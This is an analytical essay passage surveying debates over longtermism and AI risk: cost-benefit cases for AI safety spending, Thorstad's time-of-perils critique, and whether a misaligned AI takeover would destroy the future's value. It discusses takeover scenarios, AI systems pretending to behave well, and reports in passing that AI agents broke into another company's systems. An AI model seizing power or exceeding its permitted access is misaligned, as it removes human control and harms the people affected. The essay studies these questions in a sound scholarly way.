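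AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemize, while biological threats account for about $300 billion. A reader who distrusts the argument about AI could therefore support nearly everything on the list. But the AI portion is cheap enough to be justified separately. By their cautious method, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade by about one in 65,000.

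This argument doesn't resolve Lifland's objection to an earlier version that Shulman gave on a podcast. A project can be an excellent use of American taxes and still be a poor use of a donation, if the donor could save more lives elsewhere. A one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing five billion deaths worldwide saves five million lives in expectation, so the $400 billion package costs $80,000 per life. With the more optimistic reduction, it costs $16,000, which is still more than three times what a global health charity needs to save a life.

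### The role left for longtermism

Shulman and Thornley think longtermism would demand too much as a basis for public policy, though they don't reject the view itself. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for a tiny reduction in existential risk. It might cut pensions and parks to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or stop research that would have cured diseases. Voters would refuse, and Shulman and Thornley think they would be right to. The objection works against strong longtermism, but MacAskill's book defends a weaker view.

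Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists would lose very little by accepting a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, because most of the best ways to prevent extinction would pass the test anyway and further spending has diminishing returns. For example, if there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10% chance that an escaped disease destroys civilization, the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories halve the first chance, and early detection halves the second. Whichever the government pays for first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point. Their conclusion that a strong longtermist government would reduce existential risk only slightly more than one guided by cost-benefit analysis is a judgment, and the graph that illustrates it isn't to scale.

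The clearest exception is a refuge, a bunker whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save almost none of the people alive today, so it fails the ordinary test, but it might save everyone who comes after. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens pay for refuges simply because they care that refuges exist, as they do for wilderness they will never visit. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Shulman and Thornley say longtermists may persuade people to give more but shouldn't lobby, even in private, for spending beyond what citizens will support.

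A refuge is much less useful against AI than against a disease, because a hostile AI could look for the survivors. The method's bigger gap for AI risk is that it counts deaths, so it would leave out a takeover that left everyone alive under permanent supervision, unless citizens said how much they would pay to avoid it.

### Why MacAskill thinks the agreement is fragile

MacAskill disagreed with Alexander's post but conceded that even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years, a sane world would do far more to prevent global catastrophes. He didn't think that people who count the future and people who ignore it agree on what is best to do. If they do agree now, he wrote, this is "a very fragile state of affairs" that new evidence or more money could change.

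MacAskill's general advice was to promote goals instead of means. If someone who wants to protect animals tells people to eat less meat for their health, those people may switch from beef to chicken, and more animals will suffer because a chicken is so much smaller than a cow. MacAskill thought a bare warning about extinction could fail in similar ways.

People who have heard only that AI might kill them may not care what happens if it doesn't. Even if developers solve the alignment problem, obedient machines could preserve bad values forever. MacAskill thought this could destroy a large share of the future's expected value.

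They may also decide they want AI sooner. MacAskill imagined people who learn how much AI could do for them, perhaps even giving them a blissful digital immortality, and who think the chance of misalignment is small by comparison. They would then try to speed up AI development. He said this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths and give the people it saved long lives. Then about 60 million people would die for each year it was delayed. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% could accept a delay of several years if it removed most of the danger, but at 1% they shouldn't wait longer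 than about 16 months, even if waiting would make AI perfectly safe. On the total view, with a billion years at stake, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

The assumptions are optimistic about AI. If it cured diseases but didn't slow aging, an 85-year-old would gain a few years instead of centuries, and people would lose much less by waiting. But the example shows that the two camps can agree completely about the danger and still want opposite policies. On these assumptions, the 1% risk that Nanda considers enough to justify a career in AI safety is too low to justify a two-year pause.

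MacAskill's last worry was that AI progress might slow down. People who had joined because they expected to die soon would then leave, and their recruiters would look foolish. Longtermists, by contrast, would move on to the next most important problem. AI progress has not slowed down since he wrote this, so his prediction is untested.

Nanda answered that everyone who works on AI risk has to believe the claims about AI, whatever they think about future generations, so longtermism is only an additional claim to accept. He also doubted that spreading concern for the far future would achieve much if human-level AI was less than 20 years away, unless it changed which values the developers put into their systems. His argument is convincing about recruiting AI safety researchers but less so about deciding when to build superintelligence, because people who share his beliefs about the danger can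 still disagree about timing if they differ on whose lives to count.

### What persuades people

The debate of 2022 often confused whether an argument is sound with whether it persuades people. Alexander recommended the warning about death partly because listeners would find it gripping. MacAskill replied by citing message tests by the research group Rethink. He said educated members of the public responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk, and not very well to AI risk.

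One of the three most successful messages said that the pandemic showed the need to prepare for risks to humanity's long-term future. Another warned people that their children or grandchildren might well face one of several threats, even if the risk in any single year was small. The third was about ensuring a good future for "the children of their children". When Rethink asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last. But Rethink hadn't tested a message about AI specifically, and MacAskill admitted that the ranking wasn't very informative. A commenter pointed out that two of the three winning messages are mostly about risk, and asked where to find the results. The tests also predated ChatGPT, when few people had used an AI system that could hold a conversation.

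Surveys suggest that people's answers about extinction depend heavily on what they have just been thinking about. In one that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The figure rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The question follows Parfit's comparison between the two nuclear wars, and most people seem to need a reminder of the future before they agree with him. These results are useful for persuading the public, but they don't show whether Parfit was right.

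Lifland was happy to open with the danger to people alive today, but he thought speakers should be honest if their real reason for putting AI first is the loss of future generations, especially with someone who might spend a career on AI risk. On his numbers, a listener who counts only present lives could reasonably decide to fund malaria nets or campaign against nuclear weapons instead.

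## Since 2022: whether the long future is as valuable as the argument needs

For a longtermist who counts MacAskill's eighty trillion future people, a project can reduce AI risk much less than expected and still be worth more than malaria nets. But this assumes that those people will live if humanity survives AI. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that people who think existential risk is high are entitled to assume this. His paper *High risk, low reward* (2023) argues that high risk can make preventing a catastrophe less valuable, because another one will probably follow soon.

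Many critics of longtermism attack its ethics. Thorstad instead accepts, for the sake of argument, that adding happy people makes the world better and that we should weigh outcomes by their probabilities, because he wants to persuade even readers who agree with Bostrom on both points.

### Ten years of civilization

Thorstad starts from a model of Ord's. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of Thorstad's argument, notes that Ord published a short account of it in an appendix to *The Precipice*. Suppose that every century humanity gets through is worth the same amount, *v*, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of getting through this century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through the next one as well is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

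v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With Ord's risk of one in six, this comes to 5v, or five more completed centuries. (Holt's figure of six includes the century in which the catastrophe happens.)

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and does nothing about later centuries. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which add up to v/r. The project therefore gains

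(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

Removing a tenth of the one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for this century would raise humanity's chance of survival by one in 60. That would gain a sixtieth of six centuries, or ten years of civilization. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only a hundred years.

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, because when the risk is high there is more of it to remove but less future to save. A cut of one percentage point, however, is worth less when the risk is high. Going from 20% to 19% gains a twentieth of a century, while going from 2% to 1% gains half a century. Holt reached a more demanding conclusion from similar arithmetic because he assumed the reductions would be permanent.

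Ten years of civilization, with eight billion people alive, is 80 billion years of life. That is about 15 times what the same project would save if we counted only people alive today and assumed each had 40 more years to live. So future people still strengthen the case for the project, but by a factor of 15 instead of many thousands.

The model takes the level of risk as given, so it doesn't make an AI takeover less likely, and it doesn't make anyone's death less bad. Thorstad says that some projects might be worth funding for the sake of people alive today, and that his argument does little to challenge them. His target is the priority claim in its astronomical form, which ranks existential risk far above poverty or disease because of how many people could live later. (He has also argued against the idea that AI will improve itself at an explosive rate, but that is a separate dispute about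 likelihood.)

### If later centuries are worth more

An obvious reply is that later centuries may hold more people with better lives. Thorstad tries several rates of growth. If settlers spread from the Earth in every direction at a constant speed, for example, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of the time elapsed, and the value of a century might grow in the same way. Here is what it would be worth to remove a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries like our own:

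| How the value of a century grows | 20% risk per century | 0.2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 75 million |

At 20%, humanity will probably die out before growth makes much difference. The last row is also generous, since it assumes that the expansion begins immediately.

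But growth might be much more sudden than this. Karnofsky's digital people could multiply within decades, and a commenter on Thorstad's forum post suggested that each century of a mature civilization might be worth more than a billion of ours. If the value of a century jumped a billionfold after this one and then stayed there, cutting Ord's one-in-six risk for this century by a tenth would be worth more than 80 million of our centuries, even if the risk never fell below one in six afterwards. Thorstad has good reasons to reject exponential growth that continues forever, but a single enormous jump doesn't require it. The argument still assumes that such populations are possible and that their lives count, so it supports an astronomical value only for someone who accepts cosmic stakes.

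### A dangerous period that ends

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is the best way to combine high risk with astronomical value. The name comes from Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilizations either learn to limit their dangerous technologies or destroy themselves. Ord's Precipice is a period of this kind, with existential risk staying high for a few centuries and then falling to a very low level for good.

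If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, counting this one, and the safe future after it is worth S, then cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The part before the plus sign is never more than f × v, so the large numbers have to come from the rest. There, f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones, and S is the reward for doing so. Thorstad works through the formula with a risk of 20%. With Ord's one in six, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains this many centuries:

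| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 139 | 32 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 139,000 | 32,000 | 22 |

The long future is as valuable as the argument needs only if the danger ends soon and humanity is almost perfectly safe afterwards. One in 10,000 is roughly the natural risk alone, so the middle row describes a humanity that has eliminated every danger it creates. To expect to last anything like Parfit's billion years, humanity would also have to protect itself from most natural disasters.

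Thorstad uses two predicaments to show why the length of the danger matters. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but could expect a long life afterwards, you would do almost anything to survive the weekend. If you had a 20% chance of dying every day for a year, you would almost certainly not survive the year, so you would do better to enjoy the days you had left.

When the danger lasts only one century, high risk strengthens the case again. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth ten times as much as removing a tenth of a 2% risk, since the future after that century is the same size in both cases. The risk can also fall gradually. If it started at one in six and fell by a tenth every century, as in Ord's example of a risk budget, humanity would have about a 17% chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

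### Why would the danger end?

Ord's plan for reaching existential security relies on institutions and civilizational virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad complains that Ord gives few details about why humanity should acquire these virtues or how much they would help. For example, if all countries merged into a single actor, a government that now represents 5% of the world's population would have 20 times as many people to care about. That might make safety 20 times as important to the people in charge, which Thorstad thinks is far too little. But the main reason to want unity is that countries that cooperated could stop racing each other to build dangerous weapons or AI, and Thorstad's factor of 20 leaves out that benefit.

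Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more detailed argument in 2020, using an economic model of existential risk. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying, so a sensible society spends a growing share of its wealth on safety. In the model, risk can rise for centuries and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he points out that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too. A machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord doubts that anyone should develop such a machine. The model also assumes that a society spends its money optimally, which no society has done so far.

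Moving into space wouldn't quickly protect humanity from AI. It would protect people from a volcano, but Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take over the Earth and then be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". Distance might protect settlements around other stars, but building them would take many millennia.

Karnofsky and MacAskill describe something closer to the required stability. Karnofsky's digital societies could last almost unchanged for billions of years, and MacAskill's locked-in values would belong to a power that nobody could overthrow. If either is possible, a civilization might escape recurring danger. Thorstad's model is therefore a weaker objection to MacAskill's worry about lock-in than to Ord's worry about extinction, because a regime that lasts a million years must have avoided extinction for that long.

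But MacAskill fears such stability, and Karnofsky is unsure whether it would be good. A dictatorship could be safe from plagues and asteroids and still not be worth preserving. To get a large value for S, one has to show that some future civilization will be good as well as stable, and lock-in removes the chance to correct a bad one.

All these kinds of stability probably depend on advanced AI, which is therefore often both the main danger and the proposed solution. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of one entity that can manage the risks, but he sets this possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, because it means he has not refuted the argument that many people worried about AI would use.

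One commenter made a version of that argument under his forum post. A superhuman AI will either wipe us out or not, and if it doesn't, we will have a powerful ally against any later AI that tries, so we would face the risk from AI only once. That seems plausible, but it isn't enough, because Ord's estimates without AI still leave a risk of about 7% per century, mostly from engineered pandemics and dangers he doesn't specify. If that 7% continued, humanity could expect to last only about 13 more centuries after the arrival of AI, and removing a tenth of this century's risk would gain less than a quarter of a century. So the AI would also have to protect people from plagues and wars for as long as civilization lasted. As Hanson said of a central authority, an AI with that much power could lock in its own values, or those of whoever controlled it.

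### How many people will there be?

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023; a version appeared in *Ethics* in 2024) extended Thorstad's criticism to how longtermists calculate the benefits of reducing risk. The easiest mistake to see is in *What We Owe the Future*, where MacAskill draws humanity as stick figures that each represent ten billion people. If ten billion people were alive in every century for the next 500 million years, and each lived for a hundred years, there would be 5 × 10¹⁶ future people, or five million figures, far more than in the future that holds eighty trillion. But if each century carries a 20% risk of extinction, the expected number falls to 40 billion people, or four figures.

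According to Thorstad, Bostrom makes a related mistake when he says that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would save a hundred million lives on average. Bostrom treats surviving for a billion years as a single event, but humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row. The seemingly tiny reduction is therefore enormous, because even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long requires a risk per century below about two in a million, which is nearly 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century.

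Other risks also reduce the benefit of removing any one risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that a $250 billion program against biological threats would cost between 13 cents and $5 for each year of life it saved, on the highest of their three estimates of the danger. They assumed that if no plague destroyed humanity, ten billion people would live on for a million years. Thorstad added a total risk of 20% per century, and the cost rose to between $50 and $200. When he also assumed that the program would lower the risk only in this century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for a good global health charity. The same reasoning applies to AI safety research, because people saved from an AI catastrophe could still die in a pandemic.

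Thorstad's remaining objection is that there may be few future people even if no catastrophe kills us. He cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which women eventually have an average of 1.66 children. Each generation is then smaller than the last, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. This is far more damaging to MacAskill's case than a small but steady population would be.

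Nobody knows whether birth rates will stay low for thousands of years. Groups that have more children might eventually make up most of the population. Thorstad replies that their descendants may not want large families, and that fertility is falling in those groups too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answers that low fertility is unlikely to last and that many people want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad deliberately left digital minds out of this part of his calculation. If they are possible and their lives matter, we can learn very little from present birth rates about how many there will be.

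### Replies from longtermists

Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked the EA Forum whether any leading longtermist had answered these criticisms in more than a forum comment. People who replied pointed mainly to papers and reports about longtermism, some of them older than the criticisms. One of them, Trammell, who knows Thorstad well, thought every important argument had been refuted before Thorstad made it. In Trammell's view, people familiar with the subject therefore saw little to answer, and by the time an answer seemed worthwhile, most of them had moved on to work on AI.

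Greenblatt recommended a forum comment that Carl Shulman wrote in September 2022. *Duration of the time of perils*, a forum entry created by the user Pablo, reproduces Shulman's reasons for expecting the danger to pass within a few centuries. For example, cheap detectors and sterilization could stop biological attacks, local production could help societies recover from disasters, and aligned AI could block misaligned AI and enforce treaties for billions of years. Several of these reasons are open to Thorstad's complaint that they lack detail, but Shulman doesn't need to be sure of them. In the rest of his comment, which also appears under Thorstad's forum post, he argues that at least a 50% chance of reaching lasting safety makes the future almost as valuable, in orders of magnitude, as certainty would.

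The numbers support him. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to one in 10 million after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it stays at one in six forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then gains almost 14,000 centuries on average. To bring the gain below one century, we would have to put the chance of lasting safety at less than about one in 150,000. Thorstad has shown that the arguments for the time of perils are weak, but justifying so low a number would take a very strong argument against it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a broader critique of Thorstad, makes a similar point by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks that giving humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years is overconfident.

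Another commenter used basketball to explain the same problem. If a team you expected to win 30% of its games wins more than half, it was probably better than you thought, not just lucky. Likewise, if humanity survives the next 79 centuries, the risk was probably lower than one in six for most of them, so it will probably be low in the 80th century too. A model that uses our current best guess for every century leaves out this update.

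A problem with Shulman's reply came up in the same discussion. Imagine that we live in one of two equally likely worlds. In the fragile world, the risk is one in three every century forever, and in the robust world there is no risk at all. Reducing this century's risk then gains us little, because the robust world has no risk to reduce and in the fragile world we will soon die of something else. Removing a tenth of this century's risk gains only about five years on average, even though an average risk of one in six this century and a 50% chance of permanent safety make this look like an ideal time to reduce the risk. Shulman's reply therefore works only if the same world is dangerous now and safe later. AI is a good candidate for this, because building it could be very dangerous and the finished system could then protect us.

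Trammell's own example was asteroids. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, and MacAskill had argued that a donation to groups that track asteroids does more than twice as much good in the long run as a donation to the best global health charity does in the short run. Thorstad had accepted that a past asteroid survey was a good longtermist investment, but he considers such cases special because scientists can predict an asteroid's path precisely. If Trammell is right, longtermists still have something to recommend to donors. But, as another participant told him, that doesn't justify putting AI first, because nobody can calculate the effect of AI safety research in the same way.

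Thorstad has a general answer to longtermists who say that their case would still hold if they accepted one of his objections. In a podcast interview, he calls his approach "shedding zeros". Longtermists may begin with a case that is 10 or 15 orders of magnitude stronger than the case for helping people now. That case could survive losing eight zeros to doubts about population, and perhaps nine to doubts about the time of perils, but it can't keep losing them. In October 2025 he told Jacob Haimes, host of the Into AI Safety Podcast, that he was planning a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, which would combine many modest objections of this kind. He said he sympathizes with the idea that the future matters, but not with the claim that improving it is the most important thing to do now.

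This strategy works best if the objections are independent. If humanity has a one in a thousand chance of reaching lasting safety and an independent one in a thousand chance of growing to an enormous population, the chance of both is one in a million. But a single event might bring about both. An aligned superintelligence that kept the peace could also run trillions of digital people, and someone who gives that outcome a 5% chance would divide their estimate of the future's value by only 20.

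## Up to 2026: whether an AI takeover would destroy the potential

Some longtermists hope that a superintelligence that does what people want will keep the peace and run trillions of digital people. But a superintelligence that had taken over the world against our wishes might also keep the peace, settle the galaxy and run trillions of minds of its own. If those minds had good lives, much of the value that longtermists hope for would come about without us, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would not create any minds to replace us.

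This is awkward for anyone who worries about AI because of the size of the future. By "humanity" Bostrom meant Earth-originating intelligent life, and a superintelligent machine built in California would be intelligent and come from Earth. Ord would count digital beings as our heirs if they could bring about one of the best futures. So neither can say that a takeover destroys humanity's potential just because the survivors are machines. (MacAskill saw the problem in 2022, when he separated takeover from extinction.)

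### A catastrophe of replacement

Matthew Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, has pressed this point for several years. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, called their value a crucial consideration in assessing the risks of AI. In February 2025 he argued on the EA Forum that the standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions.

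The standard case for slowing AI down combines Bostrom's reasoning about delay with the claim that a slower pace would give researchers time to make AI safer. On this view, we should slow down even if many people alive today die waiting for cures that AI could have found.

Barnett accepts this reasoning for asteroids, but he thinks that applying it to AI requires the further premise that a machine civilization would be worth much less than a human one. He allows that someone could defend this premise on utilitarian grounds, for example by showing that the machines would not be conscious. But he thinks people rarely try, and he suspects that many of them are simply attached to the human species. He compares a takeover to the ordinary turnover of generations, in which everyone dies and new people inherit the world.

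In the discussion of his post, Barnett asked readers to choose between two endings. In one, everyone alive gets a hundred years in utopia and dies painlessly, and sentient aliens then settle the Earth. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and dies in pain, and a new set of humans replaces them. Most people would surely choose the first, but that shows only that they care more about a century of happiness than about the species. To find out whether they care about the species at all, he would have to offer the same happy century in both endings, followed by humans in one and aliens in the other.

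Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls this outcome a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, he writes, but not an astronomical one. Deciding whether to delay AI then means comparing the present lives a delay would save with the deaths it would lead to. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. He says the ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, though at 60 million deaths a year the figure is closer to 600 million. His conclusion still holds, because lowering the risk by one percentage point saves only 80 million lives on average.

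His view of the risk itself is easier to dispute. He thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone and that a delay would hardly help, since planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer through use. But engineers could study a crashed plane and build a better one, while nobody could study an AI takeover afterward and build a safer AI. He also saw no empirical basis for thinking that the models of the time were only pretending to behave well. Six months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in doesn't prove long-running deception, but it makes good behavior in ordinary conversations less reassuring.

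Some catastrophes caused by AI would also resemble the asteroid. Toby Tremlett pointed out in a comment on Barnett's post that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before machines can maintain themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power plants would fail and the machines would stop.

### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

A galaxy full of machines that felt nothing would be worthless to a classical utilitarian. Bostrom called such a future "a Disneyland without children".

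In March 2025, MacAskill and four other guests discussed how likely this is with users of the EA Forum in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on AI, expected a single machine to take over. He thought it would have no experiences because it would share no biology or evolutionary history with us. MacAskill thought there was at least an 80% chance that a takeover would leave a lot of conscious AI systems.

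Fin Moorhouse, who works with MacAskill, answered Colbourn by asking about octopuses. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was probably a simple worm. If the worm was not conscious, consciousness evolved more than once. If it was, wiring together about a thousand nerves may be enough to produce consciousness. This is a good argument against requiring a shared history, but it is weaker evidence about computer chips, since octopuses, like us, are made of living cells.

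David Manheim, another participant, had a more practical doubt. If a machine can be highly intelligent without consciousness, developers have reasons to leave it out, because the result would probably be simpler and more useful. Barnett dismisses worries about machine consciousness as a "deep confusion" that credits biology with a special power to create moral value. But Manheim could agree that a machine might be conscious and still expect the ones that take over not to be.

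Even if MacAskill is right, many machines could be conscious without most of them being conscious or any being happy. Dylan Richardson, replying to Barnett, suggested that a machine might have only brief bursts of experience that begin and end with each task, or spurts of agony that stop when it gets positive feedback. If machines suffered in the second way, filling a galaxy with them would be far worse than leaving it empty.

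### What would they do with the stars?

Conscious machines might still do nothing worthwhile. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a superintelligence turns the solar system into a calculator. If it enjoyed the work, its pleasure might count for something, but a machine that set out to create good lives could do far more good with the same matter. Manheim expects an outcome like the calculator by default.

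Barnett thinks we know too little to assume this. An AI civilization could be much better or much worse than ours, and he thinks we should suspend judgment until there is evidence. One piece of evidence is that developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models' values are not a random draw from all possible values. But if a system seizes power against its developers' wishes, its training has probably gone wrong, so we should expect the systems that take over to have worse values than the ones that don't.

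A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argued that people would do better than unaligned AIs. He cared about whatever he would endorse after careful reflection, and he thought other humans who reflected might reach similar conclusions. He added that some of the richest people already put large fractions of their wealth into what they call altruism, and he guessed that the share would rise. The exact kinds of beings that exist might matter much more than their number, so a small group of people who chose well could make a large difference.

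This modest case for human control depends on people reflecting and then agreeing. MacAskill said in the debate that he was fairly skeptical that people would converge on the correct moral views after AGI arrives. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher and one of the guests, expected lasting disagreement even about population ethics and which beings are conscious. If they are right, we can't assume that a human future would be close to the best one either.

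### How much would be lost?

Suppose that a human-led future would achieve 30% of the best attainable value, and that a takeover kills all eight billion people alive, who would otherwise have lived another 40 years each. For the best attainable value, take Bostrom's figure of 10³⁴ years of biological life and assume that all of them are good. The loss then depends on how well the machines do:

| Share of the best value that an AI-led future achieves | Cosmic loss, as a share of the best value | Cosmic loss, in good years of life | Years lost by people now alive |
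|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 3 × 10³³ | 320 billion |
| 10% | 20% | 2 × 10³³ | 320 billion |
| 20% | 10% | 10³³ | 320 billion |
| 30% | 0% | 0 | 320 billion |

The cosmic loss shrinks to nothing as the machines' civilization improves, while the people they killed lose exactly as much in every row. In general,

cosmic loss = best attainable value × (human-led share − AI-led share).

A larger universe increases the best attainable value but doesn't affect the difference in the brackets, which depends on what humans and machines would do.

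David Denkenberger replied most directly to Barnett, pointing out that the cosmic loss disappears only if the two shares are almost exactly equal, which is extremely unlikely. In this example, an AI-led future that achieved 29.999% of the best value would still mean losing 10²⁹ good years of life, far more than 320 billion. So Barnett can't set aside the cosmic future just by showing that machines might create a lot of value.

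But Denkenberger's reply also works in the other direction. If the machines achieved 30.001%, the takeover would gain 10²⁹ years, and anyone who cared only about the total would have to welcome it despite the deaths. Someone who thought that every share from 0% to 60% was equally likely would expect no cosmic loss on average. Because the number of years is so large, a very slight change in how well we expect the machines to do could turn an enormous expected loss into an enormous expected gain. Denkenberger says that the vast majority of people expect a universe run by AI to be worse. They may well be right, but the size of the universe is not a reason to think so.

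Barnett also objected to the table's comparison between a universe that humans control and one that machines control, because he doubts that preventing a takeover now would give humans permanent control. If it only postponed the loss of control, people would gain some extra time on Earth, which is very little by cosmic standards. Denkenberger also thinks humanity will probably lose control eventually, but even if the chance of that is 99%, the remaining 1% chance of lasting human control is worth 3 × 10³¹ good years in the top row of the table. Shulman made the same kind of reply to Thorstad. Both replies hold only if preventing a takeover today makes lasting human control more likely.

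Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who took part in the 2025 debate, explained why that might be hard. Extinction is permanent, but improvements to a society's values may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, because AI could enforce a constitution forever and distant star systems may be easy to defend. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely. A takeover might be a kind of lock-in, but preventing one would keep humans in control only until another danger arose.

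The table also rests on the assumption that a good life adds to the total no matter who lives it. St Jules, who takes a person-affecting view, rejects this. In his view, even a blissful machine civilization would not compensate at all for eight billion deaths, but a miserable one would make the catastrophe worse.

### Surviving and flourishing

By 2025 MacAskill was separating the possible outcomes more carefully than he had in *What We Owe the Future*. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, he distinguished human extinction, in which no humans or descendants of humans remain, from total extinction, in which no intelligent life from Earth remains. Participants had to say whether it was better to work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which "we" survive, with "we" defined as Earth-originating intelligent life. MacAskill pointed out that under this definition most AI safety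 research would count as improving the futures in which we survive, even when it was meant to stop an AI from killing everyone.

Total extinction may be quite unlikely. Moorhouse put it at well under 1% this century, because he found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill gave a 1–5% chance of passing a point this century after which no comparably intelligent life would ever appear on Earth. Mogensen thought the main route might be an engineered pandemic, since there is little reason to expect another species to develop a technological culture. If these estimates are right, AI is a minor source of total extinction risk, and the cosmic case against takeover must rest mostly on the risk that AIs would use the future badly.

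MacAskill's (2025) essay series *Better Futures*, published that August, divides the work differently. "Surviving" means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "flourishing" is how good the future would be, on average, if we avoid that loss. MacAskill counts both extinction and misaligned AI takeover among the "roughly zero-value" futures that people usually try to prevent.

He illustrates his argument with numbers close to his own views. Suppose there is an 80% chance of surviving, and that a future in which we survive would achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible one. Then the gain from solving each problem completely is

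- surviving: 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value;
- flourishing: 80% × 90% = 72% of the best feasible value.

Flourishing is therefore 36 times as large a problem. Raising the value of the futures in which we survive from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe. But nobody expects to solve either problem completely, and MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that flourishing may be much harder to work on. He concludes only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

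This calculation assigns no value to a takeover, although MacAskill had said five months earlier that a takeover would probably leave many conscious machines. The two positions are consistent if the machines would mostly use the stars' resources for things of little value. He and Moorhouse think a near-best future is a narrow target, and a machine with strange goals would probably miss it. A footnote in *Better Futures* adds that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems found the right moral view and acted on it.

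However, MacAskill expects people to miss the target too. If humans would achieve only 10% of the best feasible value, machines wouldn't have to be very good to come close. Suppose the whole 20% risk comes from takeover and the machines would achieve 5%. Preventing takeover would then gain 20% × (10% − 5%), or 1% of the best feasible value, half as much as in his calculation. If the machines would also achieve 10%, preventing takeover would gain nothing on the cosmic scale. MacAskill uses his low expectations for humanity to show how much we could gain by improving human civilization, but they also limit how much of the cosmic future we could lose in a takeover.

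Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, had much lower expectations. He said in the debate that a spacefaring civilization from Earth would achieve about 0.0001% of all possible value, because our descendants would mostly use the stars to run copies of themselves or digital slaves. He therefore thought that improving the future was potentially worth far more than preventing extinction. In practice he spent more of his resources on preventing extinction, partly because he preferred not to die in his 30s.

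MacAskill isn't sure that value should be counted in this way. In the debate he imagined a very large and happy society that never leaves the solar system and lasts for five billion years. Our descendants could reach about 10²² stars, so if value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, this society would have less than one part in 10²² of the value it could have had. He found that hard to believe. He also thought it would be wrong to trade this society for a 10% chance of one 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction, although the gamble has twice the expected population. If value levels off as the population grows, an AI that let people live well on Earth would have destroyed fairly little of the future's value, whatever it did with the stars.

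### The case against all or nothing

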